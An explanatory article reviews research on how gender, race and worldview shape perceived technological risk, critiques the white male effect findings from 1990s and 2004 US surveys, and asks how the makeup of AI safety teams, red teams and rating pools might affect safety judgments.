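# Gender, race and worldview in perceived technological risk, and whose judgments shape AI safety

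## What perceived risk is and who makes safety judgments about AI

Perceived risk is how dangerous a person judges a hazard to be. It often differs from the measured rate of harm, such as the number of deaths a technology causes each year. Car crashes kill far more people than nuclear power does, yet many people feel safer in a car than near a reactor. Psychologists began to study such judgments in the 1970s, when the public and engineers disagreed over nuclear energy. In the early 1990s, some of them shifted their focus from the hazards to the people judging them. US surveys found that white men, on average, rate hazards as less risky than white women and nonwhite people do. Researchers now call this the white male effect.

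That finding is also relevant to artificial intelligence (AI), because the companies and institutes that build and test AI models depend on people to judge which outputs and abilities are dangerous. Those people may not be representative of the public.

Perceived risk differs from risk aversion, which means preferring a certain outcome to a gamble with the same or a higher average payoff. Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, describe a model that separates the two. A person's willingness to do something risky equals its perceived benefit minus *b* times its perceived risk, where *b* represents that person's attitude to risk. Two people may refuse the same flight, one because she thinks a crash is likely and the other because he gives great weight to a tiny chance of a crash. Asking them in a survey how dangerous flying is would reveal only her reason.

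### How surveys measure it

*Gender, Race, and Perception of Environmental Health Risks* (Flynn, Slovic and Mertz, 1994) reports the results of a US telephone survey of a random sample of 1,512 people in the winter of 1992–93. Respondents rated the health risk from 25 hazards, including nuclear power plants, commercial air travel, smoking, radon and ozone depletion, as "almost no health risk," "slight health risk," "moderate health risk" or "high health risk." The researchers coded these answers 1 to 4 and averaged them for each hazard. Street drugs averaged 3.5 and commercial air travel 2.3. Averaging one person's answers over all 25 hazards gives a hazard index, which measures how risky that person finds the world in general. The mean index for the whole sample was 3.0, or "moderate."

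The arithmetic treats the step from "almost no" to "slight" as equal to the step from "moderate" to "high," but respondents may not see them as equal. So researchers often also report the share who chose the top answer. In this survey, 26% of men chose it for nuclear power plants and 7% for air travel. The wording of the questions matters too. These questions concerned risk to the American public as a whole, and Flynn and colleagues suspected that the gap between white and nonwhite respondents would have been wider if the interviewers had asked about risk to people like the respondent. Surveys on AI raise the same problem, since asking about danger to oneself is different from asking about danger to one's country or to humanity.

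An older method asks people to score hazards relative to one another. In 1978 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Paul Slovic, with three colleagues, had people rank 30 activities and technologies by risk, give the least risky one a score of 10, and score the rest in proportion, so that a 20 meant twice as risky. This works well for comparing hazards but poorly for comparing people, because someone who finds everything dangerous and someone who finds nothing dangerous can give the same scores. The four-point scale is therefore more useful for studying group differences.

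### Why some hazards seem worse than others

Participants in the 1978 study also rated each hazard on nine characteristics, such as whether people take on the risk voluntarily, whether skill can avert it, how new it is, and whether it kills people one at a time or many at once. The ratings were highly correlated, and two underlying dimensions accounted for most of the pattern. Slovic and his colleagues called one dimension dread, which in their later studies includes lack of control, catastrophic and fatal consequences, a gut feeling of fear, and an unfair distribution of risks and benefits. The other dimension, unknown risk, covers hazards that are new, unfamiliar to the people exposed, poorly understood by science, or slow to show their effects.

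Fox-Glassman and Weber repeated the study online in 2013. Their results for nuclear power and motor vehicles illustrate the scheme. On seven-point scales, participants gave nuclear power 5.3 for dread, 6.0 for catastrophic potential and 2.2 for how far a person can control the risk. Motor vehicles got 2.6, 4.1 and 4.4. Nuclear power also had the higher perceived risk, 64 against 50. The order in which people ranked the 30 hazards had barely changed in 35 years (a correlation of 0.83, where 1 would be an identical order), even though the sample was small, with 75 people, of whom 33 judged risk.

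Experts seem to judge risk differently from lay people. *Rating the Risks*, an early report from Slovic's group, compares experts with three lay groups: students, members of the League of Women Voters, and members of the Active Club, a business and service organization. The students and the League members ranked nuclear power first among the 30 hazards, and the Active Club ranked it eighth. Experts rated it much less risky than the lay groups did, and rated X-rays, surgery and swimming riskier. According to the report, the experts' scores followed annual deaths so closely that the experts seem to have taken "risk" to mean the number of deaths per year. Lay scores followed deaths only moderately, but dread and the likelihood that a mishap would be fatal predicted those scores well.

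Experts and lay people gave similar ratings on the nine characteristics. Both thought nuclear power was involuntary, uncontrollable and dreaded, but the experts did not count any of that as risk. The disagreement was therefore partly about what "risk" means and partly about facts. Almost 40% of respondents expected more than 10,000 deaths from nuclear power if the next year were disastrous, while a government reactor study from the period estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths.

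Slovic (2012), in *The perception gap*, reports that most radiation experts still rate nuclear power and nuclear waste as less risky than the public does, and medical X-rays and radon as riskier. He adds that knowledge alone does not explain the gap, and that trust in those who manage a technology also matters. But Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Differences in Expert and Lay Judgments of Risk*, reviewed the nine studies then available and found little support for the well-known claim that experts judge risk differently from the public, or more accurately. The early studies had weak methods. In the later ones, experts and lay people also differed in social and demographic traits associated with perceived risk, so these traits could explain part of the gap. Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2002), in *An Empirical Test of the Relative Validity of Expert and Lay Judgments*, note that the one earlier test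 of expert accuracy relied on 15 experts of mixed background.

AI fits Slovic's scheme fairly well. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026), a study of a large US sample, describes AI as typically high in novelty and low in perceived control, so one would expect people to find it risky on average. This does not show which people will worry about it. In *The taxonomy of risky activities and technologies*, Sokołowska-Pohorille and Rey (2025) had 382 people rate 24 activities, including newer concerns such as fake news online. The group averages again fell along the dimensions of dread and unknown risk, but they found only modest support for the same structure in individuals' answers.

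### Reading a gap between groups

The same caution applies to any comparison of men and women, or of white and nonwhite respondents. We can infer little about any one person from a difference between two averages. Inferring what an individual thinks from their group's average is called the ecological fallacy, and readers can easily commit it when they see a statement like "women see more risk than men".

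In *Are Women Really More Risk-Averse than Men?*, the economist Julie Nelson (2012) uses two measures to compare groups. The first, Cohen's *d*, is the gap between the groups' averages divided by the typical spread of scores within each group. She gives a *d* of about 2.6 for height, where the difference between men and women is easy to see. At a *d* of 0.35, assuming bell-shaped distributions, 64% of the higher-scoring group lies above the other group's average. The second measure, which she calls the Index of Similarity, is the share of one group that could be paired off with members of the other who gave exactly the same answer. She computes it by adding up how far the two groups' shares differ in each answer category, halving the total and subtracting it from 1.

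Nelson analyzed a survey of perceived hazards that Finucane, Slovic and colleagues published in 2000, and found *d* values between 0.11 and 0.33 and an overlap of 86% to 93%. Those gaps were statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce them, but in a sample of 1,200 even a fairly small difference can be significant.

Small average gaps can still matter at the extremes. Flynn and colleagues singled out the 246 white men with the lowest hazard scores, who made up 40% of the white men in the survey. Another 124 people scored in the same low range, but they were only 14% of the women and nonwhite men. Although the groups overlapped, selecting people for being unworried would have produced a group of mostly white men. How a safety team or a rating pool recruits its members could matter for the same reason.

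A gap in perceived risk between groups may also be a side effect of another difference between them. If white men earn more, and people with higher incomes see less risk, then a gap that looks like one of race and gender may really be one of income. Researchers address this by controlling for income, which means using a statistical model to estimate how far apart the groups would be if their members had the same income. Flynn and colleagues controlled for income, education, age, political orientation, children at home, perceived control over health risks and opinions about technology. The link between being a white man and the hazard index changed only from 0.33 to 0.31, on a scale where 0 means no link. Income and education alone therefore don't explain the gap, but factors the survey didn't measure, or measured crudely, still could. Researchers can also control for too much. If women see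 more risk because they have less control over their lives, then removing the effect of control removes part of the gap that researchers are trying to explain.

These findings assume that the people who answered resemble the people who did not. A probability sample is drawn at random from a list that covers nearly everyone, such as postal addresses. An opt-in panel is made up of people who signed up, often through an advertisement or for a reward. Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* compares three samples of each kind, all from 2021, with official figures on 28 topics. The probability panels were off by an average of 2.6 percentage points and the opt-in samples by 5.8. For Hispanic adults, on a slightly shorter list of topics, the errors were 3.6 and 10.8 points. Pew Research Center blames much of the opt-in error on "bogus respondents"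 who say yes to nearly everything.

Opt-in panels are a problem for research on race and risk because they are least accurate for some of the groups it needs to compare. NORC (2025), a survey research organization, also warns that estimates from these panels become less stable for demographic subgroups. But Enns and Marshall (2026), who work for a firm that sells both probability-based and opt-in surveys, argue in *Probability-Based Samples Can No Longer Serve as the Heuristic* that random selection no longer guarantees accuracy. They have a point, because people who are randomly selected may not respond. The 1992–93 telephone survey had a 51% response rate and included only 214 nonwhite respondents, all of them English speakers.

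Surveys of experts have a similar problem. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) draws on 272 specialists in AI risk, 68% of them men, and acknowledges that experts who volunteer for such a survey may be more worried than their colleagues.

### Who judges danger in AI work

Three groups of people make many of the safety judgments that go into an AI model, and they do quite different jobs.

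A safety team is the staff of an AI developer or institute who decide which dangers to study, test for and guard against. Its members might treat a model's help with biological weapons as a more urgent danger than biased hiring advice, choose a test for each, and set the score at which a model needs stronger safeguards before release. These early judgments affect much of the later work, because dangers the team leaves out don't get tests.

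Red-teamers try to make a model behave harmfully so that its developer can find and fix the fault. A red-teamer might pose as a nurse to get dangerous dosage advice from a chatbot, or break a forbidden request into innocent-looking pieces. Red-teamers judge which behaviors to attack and whether the model's reply counts as harmful. Developers also turn successful attacks into tests for later models.

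Preference raters compare two of a model's replies to the same request and pick the better one, or rate a single reply as safe, unsafe or unclear. Developers use these judgments to test a model or to train it, usually through a reward model, which learns to predict which answer people would prefer. Raters follow instructions that safety staff often help write, so a safety team's idea of danger can shape the ratings.

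The makeup of a team, a red team and a rating pool could matter in different ways, because a team deliberates, a red team searches for faults and a developer averages the pool's ratings. In a team, one member can persuade the rest to take a danger seriously, or can keep quiet because everyone else seems sure. In a red team, a fault that only one person thought to look for counts as much as any other, so the range of ideas matters more than the average opinion.

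When a pool of people rates safety, the verdict depends almost entirely on the average rating, and changing who is in the pool moves that average only a little. Suppose women rate a set of answers 0.3 points more dangerous than men do on a four-point scale. Raising the share of women in the pool from 30% to 50% would then raise the average danger rating by 0.06 points. Most verdicts would stay the same, though close ones could change.

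Whether any of this happens is an empirical question. It depends on whether the gaps that surveys found for older technologies also appear for AI and, if they do, whether they change what AI safety work produces.

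## National surveys of nuclear, chemical and biotech hazards

Until the early 1990s, studies of how groups differ in perceived risk mostly compared women with men. Several dozen had found that women rate hazards as riskier, and the proposed explanations were all about women: they bear and raise children, they face more violence, or schools steer them away from science. Few researchers had looked at race, but in 1993 Ian Savage reported on a Chicago telephone survey in which Black respondents felt more threatened than white respondents by plane crashes, house fires, car accidents and stomach cancer.

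Flynn and colleagues recorded both race and gender in their 1992–93 national survey, so they could compare white men, white women, nonwhite men and nonwhite women. White men worried less than the other three groups. Researchers then began to ask why some white men worry so little, as well as why women worry more.

### Four groups and 25 hazards

The sample included 616 white men, 659 white women, 97 nonwhite men and 117 nonwhite women. Interviewers asked people whether they considered themselves Hispanic, white, Black, Asian or American Indian. The researchers then combined the 113 Black, 58 Hispanic, 28 American Indian and 15 Asian respondents into one nonwhite group, although these respondents' exposure to hazards may have differed a good deal.

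White men gave significantly lower ratings than white women on all 25 hazards. They also rated all 25 lower than nonwhite women did, and 20 lower than nonwhite men did. Nonwhite men and nonwhite women differed significantly only on stress.

The table shows the results for nuclear, chemical and biotech hazards. Flynn and colleagues reported the share of "high health risk" answers for all men and for white men, and the share for nonwhite men follows by subtraction. The survey included only 97 nonwhite men, so their figures could easily be off by 10 percentage points.

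| Hazard | Average rating, men (1–4) | Average rating, women (1–4) | White men answering "high" | Nonwhite men answering "high" (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear waste | 3.2 | 3.5 | 49% | 74% |
| Chemical pollution | 3.2 | 3.4 | 40% | 55% |
| Pesticides in food | 3.0 | 3.2 | 29% | 49% |
| Nuclear power plants | 2.7 | 3.1 | 23% | 45% |
| Genetically engineered bacteria | 2.6 | 2.9 | 12% | 35% |

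Nonwhite men were about twice as likely as white men to call nuclear power plants a high risk, and about three times as likely to call genetically engineered bacteria a high risk. They rated the risk from those bacteria significantly higher than even white women did. In general, white and nonwhite respondents disagreed most about contamination from pesticides, bacteria in food, and chemical and nuclear waste, and least about stress, ozone depletion and outdoor air.

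The gap in perceived risk between white men and everyone else was especially wide for nuclear power and nuclear waste, but also for suntanning, stress and alcohol. It was narrowest for computer screens and medical X-rays, so the gap can't be only a reaction to advanced technology.

The gap might also appear on every item because white men are more reluctant to choose the top answer on any scale. This probably isn't the whole explanation, because the size of the gap varied from hazard to hazard. In later data from the Cultural Cognition Project, a research group at Yale, some white men gave environmental hazards low scores but were very worried about the harm that handgun restrictions might do.

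What people mean by their ratings is also uncertain. In *the white male*, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2005) worries that such questions measure politics as much as risk. He cites a survey item on whether abortion endangers women's health, which an opponent of abortion might endorse for reasons that have little to do with medicine. Someone who opposed nuclear power in 1992 could likewise have answered "high health risk" to express that opposition.

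### How large the gap was, and for whom

The hazard index was still associated with being a white man after controls for income, education and politics. It was also still associated with race and gender separately, and the coefficient for race fell only from 0.18 to 0.15.

The coefficient of 0.33 for being a white man corresponds to a gap of about 0.7 standard deviations between white men's average index and everyone else's (a standard deviation is the typical distance of a score from the average). That is about twice the largest gap Nelson calculated between men and women on a single hazard, but the two gaps involve different measures as well as different groups. A person's answer about one hazard contains a lot of noise. Averaging 25 answers removes much of it and makes a consistent difference between groups easier to see. Even so, whether someone is a white man accounts for only about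 11% of the variation in the index.

Flynn and colleagues argued that if biology made women more cautious, it should do so in every racial group, but nonwhite men and women perceived risks similarly. They suggested instead that white men see less risk because they "create, manage, control, and benefit from" so much of the technology.

The sample included too few nonwhite respondents to support that argument well. In the researchers' test, a gender difference had to reach about 0.35 standard deviations to count as significant among nonwhite respondents, but only 0.14 among white respondents, who were far more numerous. A gap of 0.25 would therefore have been significant among white respondents but not among nonwhite respondents.

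### The 246 white men

Some white men scored high on the hazard index, so Flynn and colleagues wanted to know which white men produced the low average. They removed white men one at a time, starting with the lowest score, until the average of those remaining equaled the average of all women and nonwhite men. This removed 246 men and left 370. The researchers then compared the 246 with the other 1,243 people in the sample.

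The 246 were better educated (43% had a college degree, against 26% of the others), richer and more conservative, but did not differ in age. More of them trusted the experts and engineers who build, run and regulate nuclear plants (63%, against 40%), and more trusted government and industry to manage technological risks properly (48%, against 31%). More of them also thought the country had gone too far in pushing equal rights (43%, against 31%), and more disagreed that the world needs a more equal distribution of wealth (also 43%, against 31%).

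They were also less willing to let the public decide. Half opposed giving local residents the authority to close a badly run nuclear plant, twice the share among the others. Similarly, 29% opposed public votes on issues such as nuclear power, compared with 17% of the others, and 32% thought society could impose a very small risk on people without their consent, compared with 21%.

These are differences in degree, and on several questions most of the group didn't hold the view that set it apart. For example, most of the 246 did not agree that equal rights had gone too far, and more than 70% did not object to public votes on nuclear power.

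The comparison also cannot separate being a white man from seeing little risk, since the 246 differed from the rest of the sample in both ways. Anyone who thinks nuclear power is safe is likely to trust the people who run it. Comparing the 246 with the 124 women and nonwhite men who scored just as low could have shown whether the profile is particular to white men, but the researchers reported no such comparison.

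### Testing the selection procedure

The procedure that Flynn and colleagues used will produce a group of low scorers whether or not they are a distinct kind of person. Later writers often describe them as one. Kahan, Braman and colleagues (2005), in *Gender, Race, and Risk Perception*, attribute the gaps to "a discrete class of highly risk-skeptical white men," about a third of all white men. The version published in 2007, *Culture and Identity‐Protective Cognition*, keeps the phrase "discrete class."

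Suppose white men's scores for perceived risk and everyone else's both follow bell curves with the same spread, but the curve for white men sits 0.4 standard deviations lower. If we remove the 23% of white men with the lowest scores, the average of the rest matches everyone else's. We could then report that 23% of white men account for the entire gap, even though the whole curve is shifted by the same amount and there is no special class of fearless men.

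The share we have to remove depends only on the size of the gap. If the gap is *d* standard deviations, we need the cutoff *z* at which

φ(*z*) / (1 − Φ(*z*)) = *d*

where φ(*z*) is the height of the standard bell curve at the cutoff and Φ(*z*) is the share of white men below it. The left-hand side is the amount by which the average of the remaining men exceeds the average of all white men. For a gap of 0.4 the cutoff is −0.73, and 23% of a bell curve lies below that point. Other gaps give these results:

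| Uniform gap (standard deviations) | Share of white men the procedure picks out |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10% |
| 0.4 | 23% |
| 0.5 | 30% |
| 0.6 | 37% |
| 0.7 | 44% |

The gap in the 1992–93 survey was about 0.7, so a uniform shift alone would have led the researchers to set aside about 44% of the white men, compared with the 40% they did set aside.

The real scores departed slightly from this simple model. It predicts that about 150 women and nonwhite men would score below the highest-scoring of the 246, but the survey found 124. White men also made up more than two-thirds of the lowest-scoring quarter of the sample, compared with the 63% the model predicts. White men's scores may therefore have had a somewhat longer tail at the low end, but that would not make the men in it a separate class. Evidence of a separate class would be a second hump in the distribution of scores, or a statistical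 model that fits the data better when it includes a subgroup, and the 1994 draft reports neither.

The size of the supposed class also varies between papers. The counts in the draft give 40%, and the abstract of the published article by Flynn and colleagues gives no percentage. A 1999 paper by Melissa Finucane and Slovic, which Gelman quotes, puts the share at about 30%, as does the abstract of the study they published with colleagues a year later.

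The 1992–93 results fit two explanations of the gap about equally well. A separate group of white men may cause it, in which case most white men judge hazards as other people do and only the exceptions need explaining. Or white men's risk ratings may be lower across the whole distribution, in which case an explanation has to cover ordinary white men as well.

### A second national survey

Slovic's group ran another telephone survey between September 1997 and February 1998. This time they sought more respondents from minority groups by dialing extra numbers in neighborhoods where most residents were Black, Hispanic or Asian. They completed 1,204 interviews, including 217 with Black, 180 with Hispanic and 101 with Asian respondents, and the response rate was 47%. The survey covered 19 hazards, including stored nuclear waste, pesticides, chemical manufacturing, cell phones and asteroids.

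Finucane, Slovic and colleagues published the first results in *Gender, race, and perceived risk* (2000). White men again differed from everyone else in their risk ratings and in their views on society, trust and the stigma attached to risky places. But the authors concluded that this difference was more complex than they had first thought.

*Discrimination, Vulnerability, and Justice in the Face of Risk* (Satterfield, Mertz and Slovic, 2004) gives more detail from the same survey. White men gave the lowest ratings to 18 of the 19 hazards and tied with nonwhite men on the other, motor vehicles. Nonwhite women rated all 19 hazards significantly higher than white men did, 11 higher than white women did, and 10 higher than nonwhite men did. The ratings therefore look more like a range, with white men at one end and nonwhite women at the other, than like one unusual group and three similar ones.

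The differences between nonwhite women and men on 10 hazards also weaken the argument against a biological explanation of the gender gap. That argument relied on finding almost no gap among nonwhite people, but some gap appeared with 520 nonwhite respondents instead of 214. Its extent is unclear because, among dozens of comparisons, a few will look significant by chance. When Satterfield and colleagues applied a stricter correction for this, only 2 of the 10 differences remained significant.

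The survey gave little support to Flynn and colleagues' suspicion about question wording. Interviewers asked about some hazards twice, once as risks to the American public and once as risks "to you and your family," and Satterfield and colleagues found a similar pattern both times.

They also repeated the procedure for isolating white men who rated risks low, and it picked out 48% of white men. A uniform gap of a little under 0.8 standard deviations would alone produce that figure. These men resembled the earlier 246. Of them, 47% opposed letting people near a badly run nuclear plant vote to close it, compared with 15% of everyone else. The findings on trust were different in this survey. According to Satterfield and colleagues' summary of the results published in 2000, white men as a whole had only qualified trust in the institutions that manage risk and preferred, more than others did,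 to control risks themselves.

Race and gender together accounted for about 13% of the variation in people's overall scores in this survey, close to the share that being a white man had accounted for five years earlier.

### Who counts as nonwhite

The larger sample also showed differences among nonwhite groups. Black women and Hispanic women gave higher average ratings than the men of their own group on 13 of the 19 hazards, while Asian women did so on only 5. No minority group was consistently the most or least worried. The sample included only 101 Asian respondents, so the comparison between Asian men and women is rough.

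A 2003 study by Palmer compared white, Black, Mexican American and Taiwanese American participants. As Kahan and colleagues note, Taiwanese American men rated health and technology risks low, as white men did, while white women, Taiwanese American women, and Black and Mexican American participants of both sexes rated them higher. If that result holds, the effect is not limited to white men. In the same study, white men did not stand out in their judgments of financial activities, so the pattern doesn't seem to be a general indifference to danger.

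*Racial Differences in Perceptions of Air Pollution Health Risk*, a study of Greater Houston, found that Black and Hispanic residents saw a higher health risk from air pollution than white residents did, while people from other minorities did not. After adjustment for social background and exposure to industrial and vehicle pollution at home, the difference between Black and white residents remained significant, but the difference between Hispanic and white residents did not. At least for some groups, then, part of a gap in perceived risk may reflect a gap in actual risk. In the 1992–93 survey, 45% of white respondents said there were serious environmental health problems where they lived, compared with about 66% of nonwhite respondents.

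### Where the gap is wide and where it disappears

Evidence is mixed on whether the gap shrinks where everyone lives next to the hazard, as it should if people who face more danger see more danger. Marshall (2004), in *Gender, race, and perceived environmental risk*, surveyed residents of "Cancer Alley," the heavily industrial stretch of the Mississippi between Baton Rouge and New Orleans. White men and Black women were at the two extremes there as well, and both groups still differed from the rest after controls. Marshall, Picou and Formichella (2003), in *Environmental Risk Perceptions And The White Male Effect*, studied the counties around Mobile Bay and the Gulf of Mexico, where industry is dense and authorities have warned people about mercury in local fish. They found white men more accepting of environmental risks, especially risks to human health.

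But *Gender Differences in Risk Perception* (Hitchcock, 2001) describes a study by Greenberg and Schneider in which men were as concerned as women in neighborhoods with several problems at once, such as landfills, hazardous waste sites, crumbling housing and crime. In better neighborhoods women were more concerned, as usual. Caterers on North Sea oil platforms showed no gender gap either. These results may be compatible with Marshall's. Cancer Alley is a whole region, where one person can live beside a chemical plant and another many miles upwind. Neighbors who share a street with a landfill have more similar exposure.

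The gender gap also depends on the type of hazard. According to Hitchcock, Davidson and Freudenburg reviewed 75 studies and found that women were more concerned than men mainly about local facilities and about nuclear and other technologies that people associate with contamination. Hakes and Viscusi (2004) summarize the same review in stronger terms, saying that women saw higher risks from nuclear power and radioactive waste but did not differ significantly from men on other risks.

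This seems to conflict with the 1992–93 survey, where women rated every hazard higher, and with a Canadian survey from the same period, where they rated 37 of 38 hazards higher (heart pacemakers were the exception). Sample size may explain much of the difference. A study with 100 men and 100 women will usually miss a gap smaller than about 0.28 standard deviations, and most gaps on single hazards are smaller. The nuclear gap may be the only one large enough for small studies to detect.

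Outside the United States, the results vary by country. Hitchcock cites studies in France and Romania that found gender gaps much like those among white Americans, and one in Bulgaria that found hardly any gap. Japanese men felt about as vulnerable as American women.

Recent studies have mostly dealt with other hazards. *RF‐EMF Risk Perception and Trust in Radiation Protection Authorities* (2026) reports how 2,169 people in Germany and Greece perceived the risk from the radio-frequency fields that phones and phone masts emit. Women rated the risk higher than men did in both countries. The gap in how threatening the fields felt was 0.19 standard deviations in Germany and 0.35 in Greece, about the same range as Nelson found for single hazards in the American survey of 1997–98. In the United States, the Cultural Cognition Project (2012) found the white male effect for climate change in a national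 sample of 800, though the effect disappeared once the researchers controlled for worldview. Gender and race again predicted Americans' views of climate risk in survey data from 2023.

The gender gap has fairly recent support and is usually small. The claim that white men differ from everyone else on nuclear, chemical and biotech hazards is less secure, because it rests largely on two telephone surveys from the 1990s. The same research group ran both, and about half the people selected for them did not take part.

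## Tests of why the gaps exist: worldview, vulnerability and trust

After the surveys of the 1990s, researchers had several possible explanations for why white men see less risk than other Americans. White men may be more likely to hold a view of society that makes claims of danger unwelcome. They may have less to fear, because they face less discrimination and have more control over their lives. Or they may trust the people who run risky technologies. Researchers have tested the first idea most fully, using a theory that began in anthropology.

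### Cultural theory and its two scales

In *Risk and Culture* (1982), the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued that people's beliefs about danger support the kind of society they prefer. People who believe an activity is dangerous have grounds to blame those who do it and to restrict it. Someone who thinks business makes society unequal therefore has a motive to believe that factories poison rivers, while someone who admires business has a motive to doubt it.

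Douglas compared ways of life on two dimensions. Grid is how far rank, sex, family and office decide what a person may do and receive. Group is how far people depend on one another instead of fending for themselves. In the early 1990s Karl Dake, Wildavsky's doctoral student, began testing the theory with surveys, using a separate set of questions for each worldview. In *Cultural Cognition as a Conception of the Cultural Theory of Risk*, the Yale law professor Dan Kahan points out that answers within a set were often only weakly correlated. He also notes that the same person could score high on both hierarchy and egalitarianism, in which case the theory gives no definite prediction of what that person will fear.

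Kahan's group instead gives each person one score on each of two scales. The first runs from egalitarianism to hierarchy, and agreeing that "We have gone too far in pushing equal rights in this country" moves a person toward hierarchy. The second runs from solidarism (which the group later renamed communitarianism) to individualism, and agreeing that "The government interferes far too much in our everyday lives" moves a person toward individualism. A hierarchical individualist is someone who scores above the sample median on both scales.

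This changed the theory as well as the measurement. Many cultural theorists, including Douglas, expected people who combine strong ranks with weak group ties to be fatalists, who think that nothing they do will reduce danger. Kahan thinks a better example of this combination is a cowboy who resents outside interference but runs his ranch by strict ranks. People with this combination are central to his account of the white male effect.

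### What the theory predicts for men and women

Kahan and his colleagues proposed that the white male effect comes from identity-protective cognition, the tendency to accept or dismiss claims of danger in ways that protect the standing of one's group. People get esteem and practical help from their groups, and they can lose both by believing something the group rejects. Kahan thinks this motive works unconsciously.

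The predictions about gender depend on how people gain status. In a hierarchical outlook, men gain status by running companies and public bodies, and women gain it mainly at home. A claim that industry is poisoning people therefore threatens hierarchical men more than hierarchical women. Individualists of both sexes can gain status in the market, so individualism should make men and women equally skeptical of such claims. Egalitarians and solidarists have no reason to resist these claims, so the men and women among them should be equally worried.

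Kahan and colleagues tested this in a telephone survey of 1,844 Americans between June and September 2004. The sample included an extra 242 African Americans, for a total of 153 Black men and 254 Black women, and it also had 519 white men and 707 white women. Respondents said how strongly they agreed that pollution seriously threatens public health, that global warming endangers the planet, and that living near a nuclear power plant is dangerous. The researchers averaged the three answers into a single score, with higher scores meaning more concern.

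White men averaged 2.83, white women 3.13, Black women 3.31 and Black men 3.33. The gap between white men and white women is about half a standard deviation.

Worldviews differed even more. Among white men, 49% were hierarchical individualists, compared with 31% of white women, 11% of Black women and 8% of Black men. Among Black men, 58% were egalitarian solidarists. The 49% figure is probably somewhat high for the country as a whole. People counted as hierarchical if they scored above the sample median, and that median was lower than it would be nationally because Black respondents, who were more egalitarian than white ones, made up 22% of the sample, nearly twice their share of US adults.

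### How much of the gap worldview removes

If worldview explains the gaps, they should shrink among people with the same worldview. Kahan and colleagues first estimated how strongly gender and race predicted perceived risk among people of similar age, income, education, politics and taste for thrills. The coefficient was 0.14 for being a woman and 0.05 for being Black. Each coefficient is the number of standard deviations by which perceived risk changes when the predictor rises by one standard deviation. Adding the two worldview scales lowered the coefficient for race to 0.02, which is too small to distinguish from zero, but lowered the coefficient for gender only to 0.11.

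The result for race is less impressive than it looks, because the other controls had already accounted for most of the racial gap before worldview was added to the model. The group averages imply a coefficient for race of roughly 0.2 without any controls, so political party, ideology and the other controls had reduced it by about three-quarters.

Politics and worldview also overlap. Adding worldview to the model shrank the coefficient for conservatism from −0.19 to −0.06. According to a 2012 post by the Cultural Cognition Project, the sociologists Aaron McCright and Riley Dunlap got a similar result when they used conservatism in place of worldview. Its interaction with race and gender explained differences over a wide range of environmental risks. They suggested that conservative white men are also defending the existing social order, a motive psychologists call system justification. The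 post treats this as a possible rival to identity-protective cognition and calls for a study that would test the two explanations against each other.

Kahan and colleagues next let the effect of hierarchy differ between men and women. More hierarchical people of both sexes were less concerned, but concern fell more steeply among men, and the gender gap closed at the egalitarian end, as the researchers had predicted. Allowing for this difference didn't noticeably improve the model, which still explained 27% of the variation in perceived risk.

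In a final model, the researchers replaced the worldview scales with a single indicator for white men who scored above the median on hierarchy. The coefficients for gender and race dropped to 0.03 and 0.02, and neither was significant. They concluded that the extreme skepticism of these men accounted for the entire gap.

That conclusion is too strong. Hierarchical men made up 68% of the white men in the survey. With those men set apart, the model compares women of every worldview with men who are mostly egalitarian. In the raw averages, egalitarian white men scored 3.18, slightly higher than the 3.13 for all white women. But egalitarian white women scored 3.32, so a gap of 0.14 remains between men and women who share that worldview. Setting the hierarchical men apart has the same weakness as removing the 246 least worried men from the 1992–93 survey.

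### Is the gap confined to hierarchical individualists?

Kahan's group has since made a narrower claim. A June 2013 post by the Cultural Cognition Project argues that the white male effect is really an effect of white male hierarchical individualists, less than a sixth of the population. For environmental risks, according to the post, no such effect exists among people with any other worldview. The averages in the 2005 draft do not support this:

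| Worldview | White men | White women | Gap between white women and men | Black men | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical individualist | 2.61 | 2.90 | 0.29 | 3.21 | 3.31 |
| Hierarchical solidarist | 2.80 | 3.07 | 0.27 | 3.33 | 3.27 |
| Egalitarian individualist | 3.10 | 3.28 | 0.18 | 3.25 | 3.30 |
| Egalitarian solidarist | 3.23 | 3.35 | 0.12 | 3.38 | 3.34 |

White men and white women differed significantly in three of the four groups. The gap among hierarchical solidarists was almost as wide as the gap among hierarchical individualists. In the fourth group, egalitarian solidarists, white women still scored 0.12 higher, but the group contained only about 100 white men and 200 white women, so a gap had to reach roughly 0.13 to be significant.

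The gap narrows as people become more egalitarian, as the theory predicts, but differences in worldview explain only a small part of it. If white women had been spread across the four groups in the same proportions as white men, they would have averaged 3.07, and the gap would have been 0.24 instead of 0.30. Four broad groups control for worldview only crudely, but controlling for it with the full scales also left the gender coefficient at about four-fifths of its original size.

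Among Black respondents, worldview made little difference to environmental concern. Black hierarchical individualists were about as worried as white egalitarian solidarists. Only about a dozen Black men were hierarchical individualists, so their average is very uncertain. If that average is accurate, sharing a worldview with white men doesn't lead Black men to share their view of environmental risk. Identity-protective cognition could still explain this if Black and white men get their status from different roles, but so could differences in exposure or treatment by others.

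*Culture and Identity‐Protective Cognition*, published in 2007, substantially revised the draft. It replaced "status anxiety" with threats to cultural identity as the motive, but it denied as firmly as the draft did that gender and race "per se" influenced perceived risk. In a later chart of the published results, which adjusts for education, income, personality and ideology, Kahan attributes the whole gap to hierarchical white men and finds it largest among those who are also individualists. The published claim therefore covered both hierarchical groups, and the 2013 post narrowed it to one. The Cultural Cognition Project's *A snapshot of the “white male effect”*, a later post on climate change, makes the more cautious claim that the gender and race differences "largely disappear" among people with other outlooks.

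Statistical adjustment could explain some of the difference between these claims and the raw averages. But in the draft's own regression, the gender gap remained significant after controlling for worldview. The gap is widest among hierarchical white people but also exists outside that group.

### Hazards that worry these men more

The better evidence for identity-protective cognition comes from hazards where it predicts that white hierarchical individualist men will see more risk than other people. If these men were simply fearless, they would see less risk in everything.

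The 2004 survey included one such hazard, asking whether women who get abortions endanger their health. Kahan and colleagues expected hierarchical women to be the most worried, on the theory that abortion rights lower the standing of women who have devoted themselves to motherhood. This was true among white respondents. Hierarchical women averaged 2.88 among individualists and 3.03 among solidarists, compared with 2.55 and 2.77 for hierarchical men. Egalitarian men and women were less worried and did not differ significantly from each other.

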